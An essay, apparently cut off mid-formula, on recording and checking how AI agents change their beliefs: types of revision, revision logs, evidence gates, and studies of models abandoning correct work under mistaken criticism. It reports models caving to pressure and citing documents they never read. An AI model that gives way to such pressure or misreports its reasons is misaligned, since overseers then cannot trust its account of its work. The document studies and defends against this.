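One coin has come up heads once in two tosses, and another has come up heads 20 times in 40. An observer who began with no view about either coin should put the chance of heads at 50% for both, since the estimate after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One more head raises the estimate to 60% for the first coin but only to 51% for the second.

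In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of observations that estimate is worth. They measured both in nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model received a set of tosses, written out one by one or summarized as counts, and gave an estimate. The researchers then added new tosses, usually 16, and asked again. They calculated the weight as w = m × a/S, where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final answer still follows the old evidence, and S is how strongly it follows the new. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses have a weight of 64 whether they are written out or summarized.

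The models treated the two forms differently. Depending on the model and the wording of the question, 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 as a full record and 9 to 151 as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. For six models, the team also picked records and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate, then showed the model the same 16 new tosses after each. Four of the models moved their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record, one moved its estimate 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary, and one moved its estimate equally far after both.

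Reasoning before answering fixed most of this. The three models tested this way wrote down the old counts, added the new ones, and gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw the full record or a summary. When they miscounted, they still followed their written total. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came near 64 with both the record and the summary, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55 to 73% of the record's weight. Coin tosses are among the easiest evidence to summarize, so it would be surprising if agents did better with audits and emails.

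An agent whose answer hasn't changed has no revision to label. But a second audit that confirms the first should make the agent less willing to change its estimate later, and an overseer who sees only revisions won't know about that audit. The agent should therefore list the evidence behind each estimate and log relevant evidence even when the estimate doesn't change. Someone should check the list, given how the models handled their own miscounts.

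### What happens to the agent's own reasons when it defers

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with their own reasons after learning what an authority thinks. Preemptionists such as Linda Zagzebski hold that the authority's judgment replaces those reasons. On the total evidence view, the person should weigh the judgment along with their own reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) discusses how both positions apply to people who use AI systems. An agent that hears from an expert faces the same choice.

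Some numbers make the difference easier to see. A security expert is right 90% of the time on questions like this one, and the agent is right 70% of the time. The expert judges the first supplier unsafe, whereas the agent's own reading is that it is safe. A preemptionist agent puts 90% on "unsafe" and stops. An agent that adds up the evidence multiplies the expert's odds of 9 to 1 by its own of 3 to 7, which gives 27 to 7, or 79%. Had the two agreed, the answer would have been 95%. (This assumes even odds at the start and that the expert and the agent make their mistakes independently.)

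The main argument for preemption is that when an expert has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own reasons risks making you less accurate. In the example, careful adding doesn't make the agent less accurate, because it sides with the expert whether or not they agree, and only its confidence differs. The agent would become less accurate if it overrode the expert when they disagreed, because it would be wrong in about four out of five of those cases.

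Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, give another argument, which seems to me the better guide to labelling.

 

They argue that an authority has typically formed its belief by evaluating the layperson's own evidence better than the layperson did. If the expert has already read everything the agent has read, then multiplying by 3 to 7 counts that evidence twice, and 90% was already the right figure. If the agent has seen something the expert hasn't, the 90% figure doesn't account for it.

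Critics reply that authorities miss things, that preemption can trap people in a community with bad authorities, and that someone who replaces their own reasons with an authority's verdict alone has no reasons left to examine. They also give the example of a doctor who one day prescribes 4,000 pills. Jäger reports Grundmann's answer to such cases: a layperson can still reject an authority on grounds that need no expertise, namely that other authorities disagree, the argument contains a logical mistake, or the claim implies something false in another field.

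Lange favours the total evidence view, but the resulting rule is to defer by default and hold back when the question lies outside the authority's tested domain, the authority shows bias or repeated errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons the authority plausibly didn't consider. This looks much like preemption with exceptions, and Constantin and Grundmann defend only a limited version of preemption, so the two camps differ less in practice than their slogans do.

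Whether the agent preempts or adds still affects the label. If it preempts, the expert is the only source, and the agent's earlier reasons stay on file as set aside but apply again if the expert turns out to be unreliable. If it adds, the expert's opinion is one entry among several, and losing it lowers the probability without necessarily changing the answer. A labelling scheme can handle both cases if the agent records its own estimate from before it read the opinion and whatever it knows about what the expert had seen, because an overseer can then work out the result either way.

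*Dangers of deference* describes another problem with deferring, which is that an agent adopts an opinion without the detail that produced it and so can't update it properly. An agent that took "unsafe" on trust can't tell whether a later patch fixes the problem, because it doesn't know what the problem was. Li and colleagues found something similar when they told models a coin's probability of heads and how often the source of that figure had been right before. An ideal observer would discount an unreliable source from the start and drop the stated probability once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both.

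### What belief-revision theory contributes

Computer scientists and logicians studied changes of belief long before language models existed. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, in which the stored reason for a belief consists of a list of beliefs that must be present, a list of beliefs that must be absent, and a conclusion. For example, the conclusion "the first supplier is unsafe" might require "the audit found a flaw" and "the flaw is in the current version" to be present, and "the supplier has patched the flaw" to be absent. If the auditors withdraw their finding or the supplier patches the flaw, the program drops the conclusion and all beliefs that rested on it, except those that another reason still supports.

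The program also required every belief to have a non-circular line of support, so two beliefs could not rest only on each other, as they do in circular reporting.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and seldom worth it, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification. Experiments also show that people mostly forget their reasons and often keep a belief after losing its original support. Doyle answered that a useful machine need not copy human habits. The work of updating grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved when reasons list only beliefs that must be present, but it can grow exponentially when they also list beliefs that must be absent. Gärdenfors's alternative was to rank beliefs by how hard they are to give up, but Doyle argued that a ranking rich enough to recover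 the reasons would take at least as much work to maintain.

Doyle also pointed out that a system can record reasons without letting them determine its beliefs. A language model with a revision log is such a system. Deleting the audit from the log shows which conclusions the model should give up, but the model may keep asserting them, so the overseer has to check whether it does.

Gärdenfors was one of the three authors, with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson, of the AGM model (1985), which became the standard theory. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, together with everything that follows from them logically. Expansion adds a sentence p. Contraction removes one. Revision adds p and removes whatever contradicts it, which amounts to contracting by "not p" and then expanding by p:

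K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

These operations describe what changed but not why. The criticisms of AGM listed in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field (Almeida and Casals, 2026), include that it has no internal way to mark where a belief came from and that it assumes full deference to new input. Under AGM, the agent would accept both the audit and the manager's message. Later variants let the agent weigh an input against its existing beliefs and reject it.

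AGM cannot represent recalculation because it assumes that the agent already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Under that assumption, an agent with the quotation in its files would already have the right five-year cost. Doyle's system can represent recalculation, since a new reason that links existing beliefs is a new step in an argument. Doyle notes that this corresponds to none of the AGM operations. AGM is still useful for a second field in the record, showing whether the agent added, dropped or replaced a belief.

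An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* shows why the record should store conclusions along with the beliefs that support them. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. Both then learn that the party won't back it. Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy and Bob now expects her not to, even though lists of their conclusions would have been identical before they learned this.

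The theory also distinguishes learning more about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you it's a book, you should conclude that there is no magazine. But if someone tells you that a book has since been put there, the magazine may be there too. In the supplier case, a test might show that customer data is in Virginia when the agent believed it was in Ireland. If the data was always in Virginia, the agent needs to recheck every earlier conclusion that relied on its being in Ireland. If the supplier moved it last week, those conclusions were right when the agent reached them. Both cases are new evidence, so the record needs the date the new fact became true rather than another type.

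### Further types, and how many to have

Some revisions fit none of the three types. An agent can change its answer because it has lost a piece of evidence, as when the auditors retract their report. Withdrawn evidence deserves its own label because an agent that later regains a conclusion from a better source should not also regain the details it took from the bad one. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, the person should not go back to believing that she had a son and a daughter, but the original AGM model restores that belief.

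A recommendation can also change because the instructions changed. If the manager writes "decide on price alone", the agent may recommend a different supplier while its beliefs about the suppliers all stay the same. This differs from deference, because the manager has changed the question and hasn't offered an answer to it. "Choose the second supplier" is also an instruction, and an agent that obeys it should still record its own estimate of which supplier is better.

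An agent may also revise a belief because it has lost context. Agents on long tasks condense their earlier work into summaries to save space, and a summary may leave out the audit. Li and colleagues found that even a summary that keeps the conclusion can change how the agent responds to the next piece of evidence. The error went in both directions, so no fixed correction would remove it. If lost context caused the revision, restoring the missing material should undo it.

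Random variation also needs a label, because Smolin and Wilder's repeated runs showed how much a stated probability can change with no outside cause. There should be an "unknown" label too, for the same reason that raters using the Admiralty Code can decline to judge.

That makes eight types. A longer list could separate human from machine sources, or arithmetic slips from changes of method, and would tell the overseer more if agents used it well. An early precedent is not encouraging, because its categories were filled very unevenly. In 1980, Doyle and Philip London sorted some 250 papers on belief revision into eight families with roughly fifty subcategories. Almeida and Casals counted 67 entries under "logical data-dependencies", two under "minimal model circumscription" and one under "manual updates".

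The more useful feature of their scheme was that a paper could carry several labels at once. Likewise, a belief revision with two causes can carry two labels, so the list can stay short without a separate category for each combination. Details such as the kind of source, the prompt and the date can go in separate fields.

Agents can't apply all eight labels to themselves. An agent that has lost the audit from its context usually doesn't know it happened, and a single run isn't enough to show that a change was random. A person or program that can compare the agent's contexts or rerun the agent must apply those two labels.

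It makes sense to ask first whether the instructions changed or something dropped out of the context, because in either case the agent can still give a plausible explanation that cites evidence. The next questions cover items that arrived or were withdrawn, then the agent's working, and finally repeated runs. The table applies this order to eight revisions in the supplier case.

| What happened before the revision | Label | What would undo it |
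| --- | --- | --- |
| A network test shows that the first supplier moved customer data from Ireland to Virginia last week | New evidence, dated last week | A fault in the test |
| A vendor-risk service rates the first supplier "high risk" and gives no findings | Deference, to the service | The service retracts the rating or proves unreliable |
| A colleague asks about the licence fee, and the agent finds that it left the fee out | Recalculation, prompted by the colleague | A mistake in the new sum |
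| An audit and an independent warning from the head of security arrive together, and either would have been enough | New evidence and deference | Losing both |
| The auditors retract their report | Withdrawn evidence | The auditors reinstate it |
| The manager tells the agent to decide on price alone | Changed instructions | The manager restores the old criteria |
| The agent's memory summary omits the audit | Lost context | Putting the audit back |
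| Nothing relevant arrives, the working is no different in substance, and the recommendation flips | Random variation if repeated runs from the same point give both answers; otherwise unknown | For random variation, possibly just another run |

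## Having the agent write the record: what it contains and when it is written

The label "deference" tells an overseer what kind of change the agent made, but not whose view it adopted, on which claim, or how far its probability moved. A usable record of a revision has nine fields:

- **Claim**: the exact statement, in the same words every time, because rewording a question can change a model's answer.
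- **Belief before** and **belief after**: the agent's probability on either side of the change.
- **Type**: one or more of the eight labels.
- **Source**: the document, person, tool or piece of working behind the change.
- **Source grade**: a letter for the source and a number for the information, as in the Admiralty Code.
- **Pointer**: the page, message or spreadsheet cell that changed the answer, with a saved copy.
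- **Time**: when the agent read the input and when it changed its answer.
- **What would reverse the change**: a discovery that would send the agent back to its earlier answer.

Suppose the agent is assessing the claim "the second supplier's system can handle our busiest day" and starts the morning with a confidence of 0.70. By early afternoon it has made three entries in the record.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
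| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief before and after | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Type | New evidence | Deference | Recalculation |
| Source | Load test by an outside laboratory | A reviewer, who wrote "I don't think it will cope" | The agent's own estimate of peak orders, which counted online orders twice |
| Source grade | B2 | F5 | None, as there is no outside source |
| Pointer | Test report, page 4 | Message 31 | Cell D14 of the order forecast, old and new versions |
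| Time | 10:12 | 11:40 | 13:05 |
| What would reverse it | The laboratory tested a different version | The reviewer retracts the opinion or proves unreliable | A mistake in the new sum |

The overseer should notice the second entry. There the agent changed its belief the most, based on the unexplained opinion of someone whose track record it couldn't assess, and the load test contradicts that opinion.

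### Measuring how much each cause moved the belief

The three changes are easier to compare as log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, so on this scale independent pieces of evidence add up.

- Test report: 2.20 − 0.85 = +1.35
- Reviewer's opinion: 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.79
- Corrected sum: 1.39 − 0.41 = +0.98

The agent's belief ended only 0.54 above where it began, but its upward and downward changes added up to 4.12 in total, regardless of direction. Deference accounted for 1.79 of that total, or about 43%, new evidence for 33%, and recalculation for 24%.

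Percentage points happen to give the same 43%, since the opinion accounts for 30 of the 70 points. But the test report and the corrected sum would then count as equal, at 20 points each. A rise from 90% to 99% would also look small, although in log-odds it is 2.40, more than any entry here.

Log-odds also let the overseer question the size of a change. A fall of 1.79 divides the odds by 6. The opinion deserves that much weight if the reviewer is right about six times in seven on questions like this one, and the F grade means the agent had no basis for thinking so. If the reviewer withdrew the opinion, the overseer could multiply the final odds of 4 to 1 by 6 to get 24 to 1, or 96%, though the agent might arrive at a different figure.

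The 43% figure is also only as reliable as the labels, and it means little unless the log excludes changes small enough to be noise.

Two existing systems keep similar records. The memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) stores the probabilities before and after each update, the time, the supporting text, and how surprising the update was, in bits, but it has no field for the type of change. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), each change in log-odds comes from three named factors: a base weight for the kind of event, the direction it points, and the credibility of the source. This makes every change traceable, but the designers set the factors by hand, and the resulting probabilities are not guaranteed to be accurate.

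### Which fields the agent has to declare

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in an agent's records by where they come from. The software that runs the agent can record a link as the event happens, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. Declared links are the weakest, since an agent can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim.

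Of the nine fields, the software can fill in the time, save the copy, and confirm that the agent opened the input before changing its answer. The agent has to declare its probabilities, the type, and what would reverse the change. No log can establish whether the input caused the change. Wang and colleagues class such links as always inferred, because establishing them requires a rerun or a similar test.

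The standard format for such records is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), which extends PROV to AI agents, describes PROV's three core classes: entities (data), activities (processes), and agents (the people or software responsible). In the first entry, the test report is an entity, reading it is an activity that used the report, and the 0.90 estimate is an entity that revises the 0.70 one. PROV can therefore record that the agent read the report before it wrote 0.90. It has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts", so a revision log in PROV would need to add these relations and the eight types.

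*PROV-AGENT* adds prompts, responses and decisions to the format. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of automated research systems, argues that whenever a model's output affects what a system does next, the record should explain why the system took that path. The review proposes linking each decision to the state of the model, the rule applied, the action taken and its consequences.

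In *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, the software keeps the record instead of the agent. It logs every action as one line and only ever adds lines. The agent can't leave an inconvenient search out of this log, but the log doesn't contain the agent's probabilities, so an overseer also needs the record the agent writes. Both records need protection from later editing, because otherwise the overseer has to trust whoever holds them. Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed.

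*Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, 2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted internet standard, proposes a label for each assertion a model makes. The label names a class of source from a fixed list, such as a file the model read, and can add an identifier and a time. An assertion the model didn't check against anything is labeled "unverified-inference", and any label that isn't on the list is in effect treated the same way. The fixed list stops a model from inventing a source class that makes its assertions look verified.

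Morrison warns readers not to treat a label as evidence that the check took place, and points out that some checks can't be repeated because what they measure, such as a live subscriber count, keeps changing. The proposal labels assertions, not changes in belief, so it could show that the agent's figure of 0.60 rested on a message but not that the figure had been 0.90 an hour earlier.

### Writing down the belief before the challenge arrives

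An agent that fills in "belief before" after reading the reviewer's message has to reconstruct what it thought. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested how much this timing matters when users wrongly criticise an agent's work.

Before the agent sees the user's reply, it writes a private Claim Checklist of the main claims its work rests on, usually three to ten. For each claim, it gives a probability and the supporting evidence, or writes "none (guess)". It also lists approaches that it or the user has already rejected. The agent then receives the reply, the checklist and a revision rule that depends on how sure the agent was and how specific the complaint is.

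| | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim at 50% or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported failure, and revise only if the check finds an error |
| Claim below 50% | If several weak claims could be the target, ask one question before editing | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

In one session, an agent had added cookie handling to a web library, and its code passed all 153 tests. The simulated user wrote that the cookie handling didn't seem right and told it to start again. Without a checklist, the agent apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. With a checklist, it had already recorded 0.95 confidence in the relevant claim and cited a passing test, so it kept the code and asked which case needed changing.

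Bui tested five of Google's Gemini models: four smaller ones (3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash) and the stronger 4.0 Argon. In the largest experiment, the models judged whether a code change met each of its requirements, before and after a complaint that named no fault. The complaint lowered their confidence about as much when the code was right as when it was wrong. The models made what Bui calls false reversals, abandoning a correct judgment, in 12.2% of cases. With the checklist and rule, the rate fell to 0.02%, or one case in 6,130.

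A smaller experiment isolated the effect of timing. Each model received 20 finished reports and calculations, of which 15 were correct but drew mistaken criticism, and 5 were flawed and drew valid criticism.

| When the agent wrote the checklist | Correct drafts it spoiled | Flawed drafts it fixed | Drafts that passed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58% |
| After reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65% |
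| Before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89% |

Writing the same checklist after the criticism, with the same rule, recovered less than a quarter of the gain. Bui's explanation is that after reading an objection, a model writes a weaker record that agrees with it. The same could easily happen to a revision log that an agent fills in at the end of the day. If the agent remembered its 0.90 as 0.75, the reviewer's opinion would appear to have moved it by 0.69 instead of 1.79, and the overseer would see much less deference than there was.

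This study only tests recording beliefs beforehand. The agents didn't have to say whether evidence, deference or recalculation had changed their minds, and no overseer used the checklists to review their work. The users were simulated, and most of their mistaken complaints were a sentence or two long and didn't include a failing case.

The revision rule may also account for more of the improvement than the checklist. In another set of runs on the 20 drafts, the five models spoiled 35 of the 75 correct drafts without help. A plain instruction to stand firm unless the reply gave new evidence, with no checklist, cut that to 4, and the full method cut it to zero. The checklist was more useful in unfinished coding work, where the plain instruction led 3.5 Flash to ignore 6 of 11 valid bug reports. With a checklist that separated finished parts from unfinished ones, 3.5 Flash acted on all 11.

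### When an early record does harm

Writing the record early makes the agent stick to what it wrote, including its mistakes. Bui also gave the models financial questions on which the smaller ones often started with a wrong calculation and most replies to the models contained a useful hint. Writing the checklist before the hint cut the pass rate from 74% to 42% for 3.8 Flash, and from 66% to 20% for 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both models did much better when they wrote it after the hint, with pass rates of 78% and 66%.

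The four Flash models also did worse with the checklist in coding sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, completing 22 of 80 tasks with it and 35 without it. They completed 29 with a selective version, which skips the checklist when the agent is at least 90% sure of its work. On 3.8 Flash, the selective agent fixed a larger share of the real bugs than the ordinary agent (74% against 52%), but across all four models it fixed a smaller share (46% against 56%).

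The strongest model, 4.0 Argon, had the least to gain from the checklist. On difficult exam questions, it abandoned only 7.5% of its correct answers under mistaken criticism even without the checklist, and its final accuracy fell from 68% to 64% with it. Agents built on current models may therefore get less protection from an early record than these averages suggest.

A revision log could avoid some of this harm, because it needs the earlier probability only for comparison. The agent can record 0.90 and still drop to 0.20 a minute later. Requiring the agent to defend the first number is a separate decision, and is risky while that number is still a guess. When Bui made the models keep every claim at 75% or above, whatever the user said, they did no better in the code reviews than if they had ignored all feedback.

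The sessions also show why the type field is needed. One agent had met all six goals of a task and had a passing test. It kept its work after a user complained vaguely, but its next checklist, which had a single field for evidence, cited the complaint there and listed the work as needing revision. After a second complaint, the agent rewrote the module, which then no longer met five of the six goals. A log with types would label the checklist entry as deference and point to the user's message, which contains no failing case.

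Free text also caused problems on exam questions where the models had no tools. They often wrote filler such as "checked manually" in the evidence field, and the checklist worked slightly better without that field. It is harder to write filler when the field requires a pointer to a particular page or test run.

The full checklist added about 17,500 output tokens (words or parts of words) to each mixed coding session, and the selective version added about 2,700. On some long tasks, two of the models never wrote the checklist even though the prompt asked for it, and 4.0 Argon wrote it in 13.5% of runs. Developers can make the record compulsory by enforcing it in software instead of relying on a prompt.

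### Three designs that require a declaration

In one experimental coding agent, the command tool accepts a command only if the agent also gives its type and a written reason of at least 20 characters. The seven types include collecting information, making a lasting change, testing a hypothesis, and verifying finished work. If either the type or the reason is missing, the command doesn't run and the agent has to try again.

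The agent chooses the type by what it is trying to find out, so running the same test suite can be a hypothesis test when it expects a particular failure and verification when it thinks the work is done. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to name the belief and say what would refute it, so an overseer has two of the nine fields before the result is in. In one run, a weaker model wrote that a count of customers should come to 4, when the instructions implied 7. Anyone reading the reasons could have caught the mistake before the final check did.

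Software can compare the declared type with the command. If the agent declares a file deletion as "collecting information", the software can reject the command without understanding the task. It can't tell whether the agent's stated reason is the real one. Journal entries are short, at about 200 bytes per action, but the agent has to write one for every command. The types also describe actions rather than changes of belief.

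*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) defines one of the more elaborate records, with 33 fields and 10 more for causal claims. The fields include the claim, the evidence, the credibility of the source, what is missing, and a history of revisions. An agent may not save a memory or proceed with a plan until there is a record with a verdict. Software rejects badly formed records and never overwrites stored ones, so corrections are added as new versions. Any system that reads the records must treat an incomplete one as a reason to hold back.

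These checks cover the form of a record, while checking its content still requires proof checkers, causal analysis, other models or people. The schema classifies the kind of reasoning a claim needs, such as causal or statistical, but has no separate field for what made the agent change its mind. An overseer comparing two versions of a record could see that the verdict had changed from "accept" to "defer", but would have to work out from the evidence and criticism fields whether a document or a colleague prompted the change.

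Chang and Chang estimate the cost per passage of text with a formula, where c₀ is the cost of detecting whether the passage contains an argument:

cost ≈ c₀ + pₐ(c_intake + c_tests) + pₐ pₑ c_debate

Here pₐ is the share of passages that contain an argument, and pₑ is the share of those that go on to a debate between models, the step that takes the most compute. If one passage in five contains an argument and one argument in ten needs a debate, the debate runs on 2% of passages. The TRACE paper gives no measured token counts and leaves the experiments for later, so TRACE is useful mainly as a list of fields to choose from.

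*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports measured results for the third design, using an agent that searches the web to forecast yes-or-no questions. At every step, the agent writes a belief state containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side, and the questions still open. It also writes a sentence or so on why the probability changed. All of this goes into the same tool call as its next search, so each estimate is recorded before the next result arrives. This is the right order for a revision log, and it takes no extra model call.

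One of Murphy's examples shows what the belief state leaves out. The agent was forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, it kept its probability at 0.65 through several searches, then lowered it to 0.28 as it submitted its forecast, reasoning that sites with static maps take years to update. (The site didn't make the change in time.) Murphy attributes the drop to the agent combining two concerns it already had, which would make the drop a recalculation. But the log entry for the search just before also includes the fact that WorldAtlas uses static map images, so a reader could just as well attribute the drop to new evidence. A pointer to the page where the agent first learned about the static maps would settle whether the fact was new.

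Software can check that the agent ran each search and when it wrote each number, but the explanation of the change is the agent's own statement. Keeping the belief state improved forecasts by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. GPT-5.4 did 0.4 points worse, a difference small enough to be chance. Running one method on all 400 questions, five times each, cost about $250. Murphy doesn't report separately the tokens used for the belief state.

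Murphy also tried replacing the agent's own estimate with a sum of log-odds. A model rated how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and a formula turned the ratings into a new probability. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 when the agent wrote down its own estimate. Log-odds are a good way to read a revision log, but an agent may forecast worse if it has to calculate its beliefs from them.

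## Having software check or compute the revision

An agent that keeps its own revision log controls both the belief and the explanation. The alternative is to store the official belief in a program outside the model. The agent still reads documents and proposes changes, but the program changes the belief only under rules that someone wrote before the work began. The model's internal belief, meaning the answer it would give or act on without the program, can differ from the official one.

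Some of these programs are evidence gates, which accept a revision only if it comes with checked evidence. Others calculate the new probability themselves from what the agent received. In both cases, the overseer no longer has to rely on the agent's own account of why the official belief changed.

### A contract for changing beliefs

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) presents a gate on belief changes for groups of agents that discuss a question and can talk one another into a wrong answer. Before the discussion starts, each agent gets a public contract listing what may change its official belief, and a program called the router enforces the contract.

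Evidence enters as tokens, which are records of things the router can check. A token might hold a passage from a retrieved document, the output of a tool, or another model's verdict on a passage. The router confirms that the token has the right format, comes from an allowed source and has a valid digital signature, and it may rerun a tool to see whether the output matches. For text, a classifier separately judges whether the passage supports or contradicts the claim.

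A trigger is a condition such as "a valid token contradicts the claim", paired with a formula for changing the probability. In each round, the router does the following:

1. It collects the tokens in the messages the agent received and discards any that fail validation.
2. It works out which triggers those tokens satisfy.
3. If they satisfy none, it applies the fallback, a default rule for rounds without usable evidence.
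4. If they satisfy several, it picks the trigger that ranks highest in the contract's priority order.
5. It applies that trigger's formula to the stored probability and writes a certificate naming the trigger and the tokens that satisfied it.
6. It logs the round, including any proposal it rejected and the reason.

Alqithami's numerical example is about whether a news claim is true, but the numbers also fit the claim "the first supplier meets our security requirements", to which the agent gives a probability of 0.60. The contract has two triggers. A valid token against the claim divides the odds by 4, and a valid token for it multiplies them by 4. The trigger against the claim takes priority. The fallback moves the probability a tenth of the way towards 0.50.

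In the opening round a colleague writes, "Everyone agrees they aren't secure." The message has no token, so the router applies the fallback:

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59

In the next round, someone sends the security audit. The router validates it, and the classifier labels it as contradicting the claim. The odds fall from 1.44 (0.59/0.41) to 0.36, a probability of about 0.265. The official answer switches from yes to no, and the certificate points to the audit.

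The contract writer chose the factor of 4 rather than measuring how strong the audit is. The fallback is also a choice, and it lets pressure have some effect. Ten empty messages in a row would lower an agent's belief from 95% to about 66%, although no number of them could lower it below 50%. A fallback that left the belief unchanged would suit a revision log better, because the overseer would otherwise see a string of small changes with no cause.

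### What Alqithami proves

The main guarantee is that messages without valid tokens can't change the official answer or raise confidence in it, however many agents send them. This requires three assumptions: every trigger requires at least one valid token, the fallback never changes the top answer or raises the agent's confidence in it, and the router either calculates the stored probability itself or verifies the agent's calculation. A group therefore can't reach a new, confident consensus without evidence. But without evidence, a group that starts out confident and wrong will also stay wrong, though it may become less confident.

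If the triggers and formulas also don't depend on who sent a token or how the message was worded, two conversations with the same valid tokens in the same rounds produce identical official beliefs, whatever the manager's rank or tone.

Alqithami also works out that when an official answer first changes from right to wrong, at least one of five faults must be present: the router miscalculated, the certificate should have failed a check, a token was out of date or belonged to another task, a token was false or misleading, or the contract's formula was unsound. An overseer can look for the first three in the log, but finding out whether a document was false takes knowledge from outside the log.

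Expiry dates on tokens prevent someone from reusing last year's audit, but the router could still count this year's audit twice. In the example, counting it a second time would lower the probability from 0.265 to 0.08. The contract needs either a list of tokens it has already counted or a formula that recalculates the belief from the full set of distinct tokens each time.

### What the gate cost in two tests

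In one test on 3,000 questions from KAIROS, a benchmark of how models respond to peer pressure, GPT-4o scored 72.4% when it answered alone, 67.8% after it interacted with other agents, and 69.8% when it also had a chance to reflect. After reflection, 697 of its answers differed from those it gave alone: 327 went from right to wrong, 249 from wrong to right, and 121 from one wrong answer to another.

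None of the messages contained a token, so the gate blocked all 697 changes and the score went back to 72.4%. This result follows from the rules, so the test doesn't measure how well a gate handles evidence. It does show that when evidence is absent, a gate blocks good changes along with bad ones, in this case about three good changes for every four bad ones.

The other test did include evidence. Alqithami took 200 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims to be classified as supported, contradicted, or lacking enough information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered each claim alone, then under various combinations of retrieved passages and persuasive messages arguing against its original answer. The gate accepted the answer the model gave after seeing both passages and messages only if the classifier, having read the passages, reached the same verdict and the model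 had cited the relevant document. Otherwise the official answer did not change.

| What the model saw, and which answer became official | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 49.0% |
| Passages, no pressure | 61.5% |
| Pressure from three messages, no passages | 23.5% |
| Passages and pressure, no gate | 33.5% |
| Passages and pressure, with a gate that only requires a citation | 33.5% |
| Passages and pressure, with the full gate | 53.0% |
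| The same gate, but rejected changes lead to the answer given under pressure alone | 29.5% |

The gate raised accuracy under pressure from 33.5% to 53.0%. That is four points higher than the accuracy of the model's original answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A gate that required only a citation accepted 196 of the 200 answers, and 132 of those were wrong. The model also cited documents in 120 of its 200 original answers, although it hadn't seen any. A citation in an agent's own record is therefore of little use until software has confirmed that the document exists, the agent opened it, and its content bears on the claim.

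In clean retrieval, where the model read the passages without pressure, it corrected 45 of its original answers and spoiled 20. With pressure and the gate, it corrected 20 and spoiled 12. The gated run had 8 fewer new mistakes but 25 fewer corrections, which left 17 fewer correct answers across the 200 claims. Some of that loss comes from the pressure, because Alqithami tested the gate only on answers given under pressure. If an overseer can keep the pressure out of the agent's context, for instance by giving only the documents to a fresh copy of the model, that may work better than gating an agent that has already read the messages.

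By design, this gate could also never approve a change to "not enough information", the right answer for 77 of the 200 claims, because the classifier could not issue a token for a lack of evidence. For the same reason, the gate would block an agent from lowering its confidence when it rightly realises it was too sure.

Of the 51 answers the gate accepted, 20 were wrong. The classifier's verdicts of "supported" or "contradicted" were right only half the time. Alqithami had aimed for 80% during calibration but found no setting that reached it. A current model would probably misread fewer abstracts, but misreading a genuine document can always lead to a wrong conclusion.

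### Computing the belief from the arguments

*Belief Engine* uses software to calculate the agent's belief, without the agent first proposing a change. The software gives the belief to the model, which writes its next message accordingly. The designers built it to simulate debates between people with different levels of open-mindedness.

A separate language model splits each incoming message into claims and marks each one as for or against the proposition. A classifier trained on people's ratings of argument quality then gives the claim a strength, s, between 0 and 1. If two claims on the same side are nearly identical, only the stronger one counts. The software adds up what remains:

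L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

Here p is +1 for a claim in favour and −1 for a claim against. For arguments the agent started with, γ is the anchoring setting, a. For later arguments it is the uptake setting, u. The log-odds L then give a stance between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully for):

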